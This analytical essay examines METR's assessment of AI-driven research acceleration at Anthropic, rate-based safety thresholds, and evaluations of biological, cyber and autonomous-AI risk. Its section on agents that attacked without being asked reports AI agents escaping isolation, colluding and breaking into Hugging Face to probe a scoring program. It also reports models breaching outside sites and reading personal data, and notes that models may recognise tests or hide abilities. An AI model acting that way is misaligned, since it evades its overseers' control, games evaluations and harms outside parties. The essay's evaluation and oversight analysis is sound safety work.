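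The company also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because 1.97 and 2 fall on opposite sides of the threshold but no available measurement could distinguish them.

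METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with its larger assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. The policy had taken effect only a week before that date, so Anthropic may have set the threshold at a level it had already reached. An early-warning threshold is supposed to be low, but one set that low would leave almost no time to prepare.

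### What METR measured

METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. For this study, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and its efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, according to the access list that Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover some topics. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

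METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main published number on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

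METR's estimate of the speedup was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had earlier reported in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that this was because it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October, respectively.

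These models also help to distinguish a lasting speedup from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually large training run adds another 10. The index rises 20 points that year, as it would if the pace had doubled. The difference would show only in the following year, when the index would rise 10 points if the jump was a one-off and 20 if the faster pace lasted. Mowshowitz writes that someone could argue from the public models alone that there was one jump at Mythos and no other change, but could no longer argue this once the internal models were included.

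The published interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimated speedup also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

Rodriguez gives a more reassuring account in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. She says that METR varied the statistical methods, the benchmarks and the models, and that almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old pace. Both accounts can be right, because the result seems to depend little on which tests and models METR used but a lot on how it converted test scores into a scale of capability. More testing can't remove that dependence, because benchmark scores have no natural unit.

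METR judged overall that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had probably doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project agreed.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that the faster pace of improvement was not caused by faster growth in computing power, the obvious alternative explanation. It had Anthropic's figures for the computing power used for training. Anthropic's computing power does keep growing, but steady growth would only sustain the old pace.

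The remaining possible causes of the speedup were staff, data, new ideas and AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. It called this a subjective estimate with a lot of uncertainty. Part of the evidence was that progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Rodriguez quotes a researcher who described colleagues finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

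If hiring or a research breakthrough caused much of the extra speed in late 2025, and AI's contribution then grew, the pace would have stayed near 2 only if the other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. They may have, since the effect of a hiring spree or a single discovery doesn't last forever. The pace may instead have kept climbing, a possibility that Rodriguez reports METR considered. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which happened.

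The 80% also helps to explain how Anthropic could meet its threshold while AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. The policy compares the present pace of research with an earlier one, while the August statement compared research with AI to research without it. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's added help would be 1.2. AI would then make research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast.

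Staff gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under the rough formula Kwa used to convert researchers' output into the pace of research, a 12-fold gain would make progress almost four times as fast (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), above the whole range METR considered likely. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, which seems right, since people answered with little effort.

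### Evidence that readers can't check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

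In the statement ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, because a competitor would like to know how Anthropic doubled its pace. But it is a better reason to hide the causes of the speedup than to hide its size, and KSL reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

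Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Anthropic could also let a second outside team read the unredacted evidence and say whether it agrees with METR. That would reveal little to competitors, and readers would no longer have to rely on one group's judgement.

### The filing and the system card

Anthropic made share-sale filings on 26 October, 2 November and 10 November. In the last filing, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold. Rodriguez says that the company based this on how fast it was progressing and what it expected from its next models, and that it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

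In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic tentatively concluded that the model had not met the threshold. This is less contradictory than it sounds because there are two routes to the threshold. Nothing in METR's assessment suggests that any Claude model can replace Anthropic's researchers. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. A company can therefore be progressing at twice its old speed even if its model falls well short of replacing its researchers.

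This leaves a gap in how Anthropic reports risk. Most people look for a model's dangers in its system card, but a threshold based on the pace of research isn't tied to any one model. In this case, readers would have found the system card reassuring but not the filing.

An investor filing is also an odd place for a safety announcement. A company that sells shares has legal reasons to mention risks early, and it may benefit if investors hear that it is progressing quickly. Neither motive makes the statement false, but the filing doesn't replace a technical explanation. McCandlish had promised one on 5 November, when he said that Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of its pace, its position under the policy and new safety measures. On 30 November, Amodei announced a 14-day wait.

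According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned that by the time it reached the threshold, it would have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its AI, and would monitor everything happening inside its own AI development. People can check whether it has done these things without knowing whether the true speedup is 1.8 or 2.2.

### How others read the evidence

Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, so her view is not an independent check on its findings, but she reached it before the filing. Mowshowitz agreed with the findings and was mainly surprised that they surprised so many people. He pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier.

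Toby Ord makes the strongest published objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time gain. Once he allows for this, progress on the same index is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If he is right, Anthropic's test scores don't show that it reached the threshold.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. This is a good reason to think that Ord hasn't refuted METR. But it doesn't answer Ord's point about the index, and it relies on evidence that neither Ord nor the public can examine.

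The estimates in circulation differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Research with AI compared with research without it | Less than 2 |
| METR, from the private August report | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Pace of progress, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
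| METR, November | Index scores, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Ord | Index scores, allowing for a larger training run | 1.4 |
| METR, November | Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3–3) |

Another reason for doubt is that the speedup looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli checked part of this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

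METR acknowledges that its results may overstate or understate the acceleration. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much faster AI is improving at messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% faster than the baseline METR used, a speedup of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. But mathematics test scores may understate progress in that field, because their improvement has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

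Several forecasters revised their forecasts substantially in response. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year. If METR is right, their earlier forecasts were clearly too low. But a doubled pace on checkable tasks doesn't by itself imply superintelligence by 2028. The pace would also have to keep rising, and research judgement would have to improve too.

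### By the time a speedup shows

Anthropic's progress sped up in about October 2025, and METR published its finding 13 months later. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because scores lag the research behind them and the trend in scores becomes visibly steeper only after several more models.

Requiring two years' progress within one full year adds a further delay. If the pace suddenly doubles, the previous year's progress amounts to only 1.5 years' worth after six months, and it takes the whole year to reach two. If the pace triples, meeting the requirement still takes six months. Fitting a line only to the newest models gives an earlier answer, but it relies on fewer scores and makes it easier to mistake a jump for a trend.

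Anthropic avoided some of this delay by considering what it expected from its next models. This was sensible, because people inside the company see training results and promising experiments long before outsiders see published scores. But expectations are harder to check than scores. A company under pressure could base its decision on lower expectations than its researchers hold, and nobody outside would know until the models came out.

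The delay is long compared with the time it leaves for a response. Nearly four months passed between 15 July, when METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold, and the filing on 10 November. At double speed, Anthropic would have made almost eight months' worth of progress at its old pace in that time. Unreleased models make this worse for the public, because researchers can already be using one to build its successor while everyone else is still testing its predecessor.

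### A doubled pace and a runaway pace

The pace of progress can double once without doubling again. One company might stay at twice its old speed, while another makes two years' progress in 12 months, two more in the next six months, two more in the next three, and two more in the next six weeks. After 12 months, both companies have made two years' progress. After 22.5 months, the steady company has made 3.75 years' progress and the accelerating one has made eight.

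Both would have met Anthropic's threshold on the same day. The policy was not designed to tell them apart, and doing so requires knowing whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, which is the question behind the feedback models described earlier. METR looked for evidence on this by examining bottlenecks, and found none in algorithms, computing or data that would probably stop further progress within 12 months. But its view had changed several times as it learned more, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion. The finding is a good reason not to count on a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that a runaway has begun.

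Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. The extrapolation also assumes that AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them lie on one curve. The people METR interviewed described almost entirely AI that assists researchers.

### Thresholds on the rate of progress

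A threshold based on the pace of research has an advantage over one based on benchmark scores, because nobody has to know which score is dangerous or which missing skill holds AI back. If AI speeds up research in a way that no test anticipated, the faster progress should eventually appear anyway. A pace threshold also applies while people and AI are still working together, the case that METR accused Anthropic of overlooking in February.

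The rate of progress doesn't measure how capable the models already are. A company with weak models could double its pace by copying a leader's methods and still pose no danger. The leader could reach a dangerous level at a normal pace. A rate threshold is most useful for judging how much time people have to react. It works best alongside thresholds for specific abilities and can't replace them.

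The threshold's meaning also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's performance with the company's own performance from March 2024 to October 2025. A company that updated its baseline every year could increase its pace 1.9-fold each year, and so speed up enormously, without ever reaching a threshold set at a doubling. If the baseline were fixed to a slow period, a company would reach the threshold too early. If several companies shared one threshold, they would at least have to agree on the index, the baseline years and how to count unreleased models. Otherwise a company could meet or avoid the threshold through its choice of method.

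The required level of confidence matters even more. Suppose every estimate of the pace has the same proportional uncertainty as METR's, so that a central estimate of 2 could mean anything from 1.3 to 3. With the same written factor of 2, a company that has to act as soon as it can't rule out a doubling must do so when its central estimate reaches about 1.33, while a company that only has to act once it is sure of a doubling can wait until its central estimate reaches about 3.1.

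The cautious rule makes more sense for an early warning. False alarms would waste money and time, but the safeguards Anthropic planned for this point, such as better protection against theft, would be useful even if the pace had risen by only half. A rule requiring a long pause would need stronger evidence, since companies would otherwise have a strong reason to dispute every estimate.

### Measuring automation directly

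A company can measure how much of its research is done by AI, rather than infer AI's contribution from how fast models improve. Such measures can change before new models appear, so they could serve as the leading indicators that METR asked for. However, each measure Anthropic has used has a weakness.

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward employees for writing more lines, so the increase at least isn't a response to a target. If a safety rule depended on the amount of code merged, that amount would probably become a target.

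Surveys take little effort and can cover work that leaves no record. However, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says readers of the fourfold figure couldn't tell exactly what the company had asked or how long people had spent answering. It asks Anthropic and its senior staff to estimate a precisely defined quantity themselves and to explain their estimates, even when part of the evidence has to stay secret. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic could reasonably leave out a survey it doesn't find meaningful. This is good advice, because careful estimates from a few people who know what limits research are more useful than quick survey answers from hundreds.

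The share of research tasks that Claude leads under human supervision comes closest to measuring automation directly. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

The date depends heavily on the curve. Suppose that the share was 1% in February and 26% in August. It would reach 90% around the end of 2027 on a straight line, but by early 2027 on an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology spreads. Two figures aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and both dates would be too early if the remaining tasks are the ones that need the most judgement. The last tenth of the work could also limit the pace of the whole, as explained in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks.

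METR saw some measures that may be more informative. One is the amount Anthropic spends on running AI agents. Companies don't usually spend large sums on help they consider useless, so this is better evidence than a poll, although it would have to be adjusted for price changes. Another is algorithmic efficiency over time, or how much less computing Anthropic needs to reach the same result. This measures what research achieves instead of how busy the researchers are, but it would miss new abilities that don't make training more efficient.

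A company could publish several of these numbers every quarter without explaining how it achieved them. If the share of tasks led by AI, the spending on agents and the gains in efficiency all rose together, outsiders would have good reason to believe automation was speeding up research. If only the first two rose, a bottleneck might be keeping the extra work from producing faster progress. These figures wouldn't show how far away runaway self-improvement is, but they could show an acceleration in research months earlier than a trend line through benchmark scores would.

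## Tests, trials and incidents bearing on lethal capability

Evaluators have to test separately whether a model could get people killed, because a doubling in the speed of a company's research doesn't show this. They focus mostly on three dangers: people could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, they could use it to attack the computers that hospitals or power grids depend on, or an AI could act against people without being asked to.

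Each danger has its own threshold, and a model could cross one while still far from the others. A complete test for any of these dangers would kill people, so evaluators measure something safer and infer from the results how close a model is to the threshold.

| Danger | What evaluators measure | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Answers to expert questions, the quality of written plans, novices' success at harmless laboratory work | Whether someone could get the materials, make a working weapon and use it |
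| Cyberattack | Security flaws a model finds, steps it completes in a simulated network | Whether it would succeed against defended systems, and whether anyone would die |
| AI acting on its own | How often a model exceeds its instructions in a simulation | Whether it would do so elsewhere, and whether people could stop it |

### What a failed test rules out

Many of these measurements serve as rule-out tests, in which the evaluator picks a task that anyone able to cause the harm could also do.

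This works only if the task is easier than the harm. A model might fail an exam about rare viruses yet know all it needs to about a common one. The evaluators must also have tested the model at its most capable, with good tools and enough attempts. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the omission was unlikely to have hidden much.

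An example with invented numbers shows how much this effort matters. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and harmless models fail their test 80% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 0.7%. If careless testing makes a dangerous model fail half the time, a failure lowers it only to 6.5%. If the test has instead saturated, so that harmless and dangerous models both pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

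Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing at MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much. Tests can't establish an upper bound, because someone else might get more out of the same model. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that tests can't reliably forecast what future models will be able to do.

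No test gives a guaranteed upper bound on a model's capability, but a probable one is still useful. If evaluators try hard to get dangerous help from a model and fail, that is evidence that the model can't provide it. This kind of evidence runs out as models improve, and written biology tests now provide little of it.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post on testing AI in biology. Until recently, companies had been able to cite below-expert scores on such tests as a reason to rule out serious risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than people who had only the internet, and even better than experts.

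*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody told them which methods or materials to choose.

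The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or increased it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

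The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to roughly 12%. The main result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, although it is evidence against a very large effect.

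Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI would raise success at a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

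Most forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the result.

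### Why the novices got so little help

A written test gives the model a precise question, usually from an expert. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This suggests novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by watching and doing.

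Bad advice seems to have mattered too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. In the DNA task, participants had to pick the right pieces from a supplied collection and assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. Many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones, so their failures may not reflect poor hands-on skill. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual step could have been as high as 41% (12/29) rather than 21% (12/56).

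If better advice had got all 60 people who requested materials to the manual step, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is a high estimate, since the 29 who chose correctly were probably more careful than the rest. Still, much of the barrier in that task came before the manual step, and a better model could remove it with advice alone. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

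*Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants wrote plans with a model's help. Those who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, level with or slightly above earlier models. The test scores barely reflected an improvement that cut critical failures by about a third. However, a plan with four critical failures would presumably still not work.

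The Active Site trial was easier than making a weapon, because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Their poor results are therefore reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. But many participants didn't use the models' full capabilities, and the trial didn't cover trained biologists. A company also can't safely apply the result to models released a year later.

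Trials like this are also slow. METR writes that four people worked on this one for over a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building leading biology benchmarks. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. This could show how benchmark scores relate to laboratory success, at least for the task in the trial.

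### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic's policy distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

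Anthropic treats its recent strong models as having reached the first level but not the second. It classed Claude Opus 5 this way, for example, in that model's system card. This can be consistent with the trial, in which people with roughly that background got no significant benefit. The models are newer than those in the trial, and a company can treat a model as having reached a level as a precaution, without proof that it has.

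Version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the second level, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the old description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new one, a model reaches the level only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

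Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds closer to the old wording of CB-2 than to the new. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only AI's ability to replace scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. For instance, a team that already has good specialists might use AI to work through many more designs than it could alone. The new wording may be easier to apply, but a model could make that team far more dangerous without meeting the threshold.

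In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). There were five examples, and Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, stresses that the users in all five tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards. He also quotes two people who saw the cases as less grave. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen no example that required AI, though he thought AI put the methods within more people's reach. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence, said nobody could determine from the published material whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme.

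The cases are good evidence that some people want this kind of help and will make an effort to get it. Nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude, so the cases are poor evidence of uplift.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that scientists have shown AI models can design new viruses, but these infect bacteria, not people. We can only infer whether the same methods would work for a human virus, and nobody should run the experiment that would settle it.

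### Cyberattacks

Evaluators can run more realistic tests in cybersecurity, because a simulated network runs much the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the institute reported that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

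In a chain this long, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of attacks completed. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes all 32 in 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. The average number of steps completed is therefore a better early warning than the number of completed attacks, which stays near zero until the model is already very capable. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

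The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A completed run shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, but not how well it would do against a bank with a security team.

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can do. By May 2026, the newest models were ahead of the trend it had measured. Anyone who had used that trend to predict when AI would reach a certain level would have predicted too late a date, and could have worked out the size of the error only afterwards.

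In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the company's first launch at that level. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

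The August statement meant that OpenAI's test results no longer reassured the company. By September, it was claiming that the model had the ability, which requires much stronger evidence. The two decisions became public 25 days apart, and the step from High to Critical had taken about seven months. OpenAI then released Astra with safeguards that make it refuse advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities.

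Neither level measures deaths. To kill on a large scale, an attacker would have to damage something like a water or power system and keep it from working despite efforts to repair it. Any evidence that an attacker could do this would come from studies of infrastructure and past attacks, not from test scores. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's risk report leaves cyber risks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice.

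### Agents that attacked without being asked

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. METR investigated the incident and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

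This was partly predictable from earlier tests. OpenAI had treated its models as highly capable at hacking since February, so a successful break-in should not have been a surprise. The tests gave much less warning that agents would attack an outside company unprompted, or that hundreds would cooperate. OpenAI evidently didn't expect either, since it had relied on the isolation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

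A test of one agent at a time can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting an attack. In 100 separate test runs, evaluators would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is about 70%. If the agents can talk to each other, one may be enough. No agent would need to become more capable between the test and the incident.

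After the incident, the UK AI Security Institute tested this kind of behaviour more directly. In a simulation it reported in September, a model could attack targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These rates apply to one scenario, but they are too high to dismiss the attacks as flukes.

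Anthropic has been affected as well as OpenAI. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, a Russian newspaper report on Anthropic's share filing, describes four of the company's models getting onto the internet and breaking into outside sites. One of them gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a user's personal information.

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations can't robustly assess the risks from autonomous AI, and these incidents support their argument. Evaluators can at least imitate a human attacker when testing for misuse, but to assess autonomous action they need to know what a model will do when it has more freedom, more contact with others and perhaps no reason to think anyone is testing it. Anthropic's August risk report lists these limitations: models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes,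 and they may change suddenly with scale.

These break-ins are still far from an AI killing people. The Hugging Face agents attacked computers, apparently to learn about a score, and OpenAI contained them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, bought the materials or released a pathogen by itself. The incidents do set a lower bound on what agents can do, since agents have already carried out a large, coordinated attack that their developer neither wanted nor noticed in time.

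### Tripwires and missed warnings

Tests can't show exactly where a model becomes dangerous, so a company can choose an easily measured score well below that point and promise to act when a model reaches it. Magic, which develops AI for programming, did this in 2024. It promised that if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it would set up a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities before developing the model much further or releasing it.

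The rule has advantages. Anyone can run the benchmark cheaply, and a company can't easily dispute whether a score is above 50%. The rule triggers further testing rather than a shutdown, so a false alarm does little harm. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a model that is good at programming contests is more likely to be good at other things.

But a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench has no known relation to any lethal ability. The benchmark also keeps adding new problems, so the same score can represent different levels of skill in different years. And a model could be weak at programming contests but strong in biology, where a single strong skill may be enough to do harm. That risk is tolerable for a company that only builds coding models, but a general developer would need tripwires in biology as well. Leading models from other companies passed 50% long ago, and a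 tripwire can't give any further warning about a model that has already passed it.

Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when warnings fail. They describe a testing programme as a function that gives the chance of detecting each level of danger. They assume that more severe abilities are harder for AI to achieve and that evaluators test for them differently. Testing can then go wrong by making AI look less dangerous than it is, or by revealing only later that it has crossed a threshold.

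If a company tests every three months and each round has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, there is a 12.5% chance that three rounds in a row will miss it. The risk may be greater in practice, because evaluators who lack the right software or don't know what to ask will probably miss the ability every time for the same reason. The real detection rates are unknown, since nobody knows how many dangerous abilities evaluators have overlooked.

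Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model wouldn't become dangerous between one test and the next. The company later admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict such a buffer. It relied on rough predictions instead and considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

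### The case for an early alarm, and its price

People who defend early triggers reply that a warning can be useful without showing how close the danger is. If safeguards are cheap compared with the disaster, a small chance of danger justifies them. For example, if safeguards cost $100 million a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards pay for themselves if they lower the annual chance of disaster by one in 10,000. A company can reasonably act on such numbers without knowing the exact threshold, though it needs some idea of the probability.

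In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to the summary of the model's *System card*. Participants in the Active Site trial that summer used Opus 4, among other models, without safety classifiers. The trial found no significant benefit, which suggests that Anthropic's concern may have been premature, at least for novices working in a laboratory, but the interval around that result is too wide to be sure.

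An early warning of this kind is useful. METR points out that recent safeguards probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have them ready too late. Using them early also shows developers how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company refined the filter, which reduced these substitutions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could then answer ordinary medical and school questions. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

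False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous users are rare. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless questions. It would block about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave 150. Some of the people it blocks will be working on vaccines or treatments, so false alarms can lead to deaths as well as lost money and annoyance.

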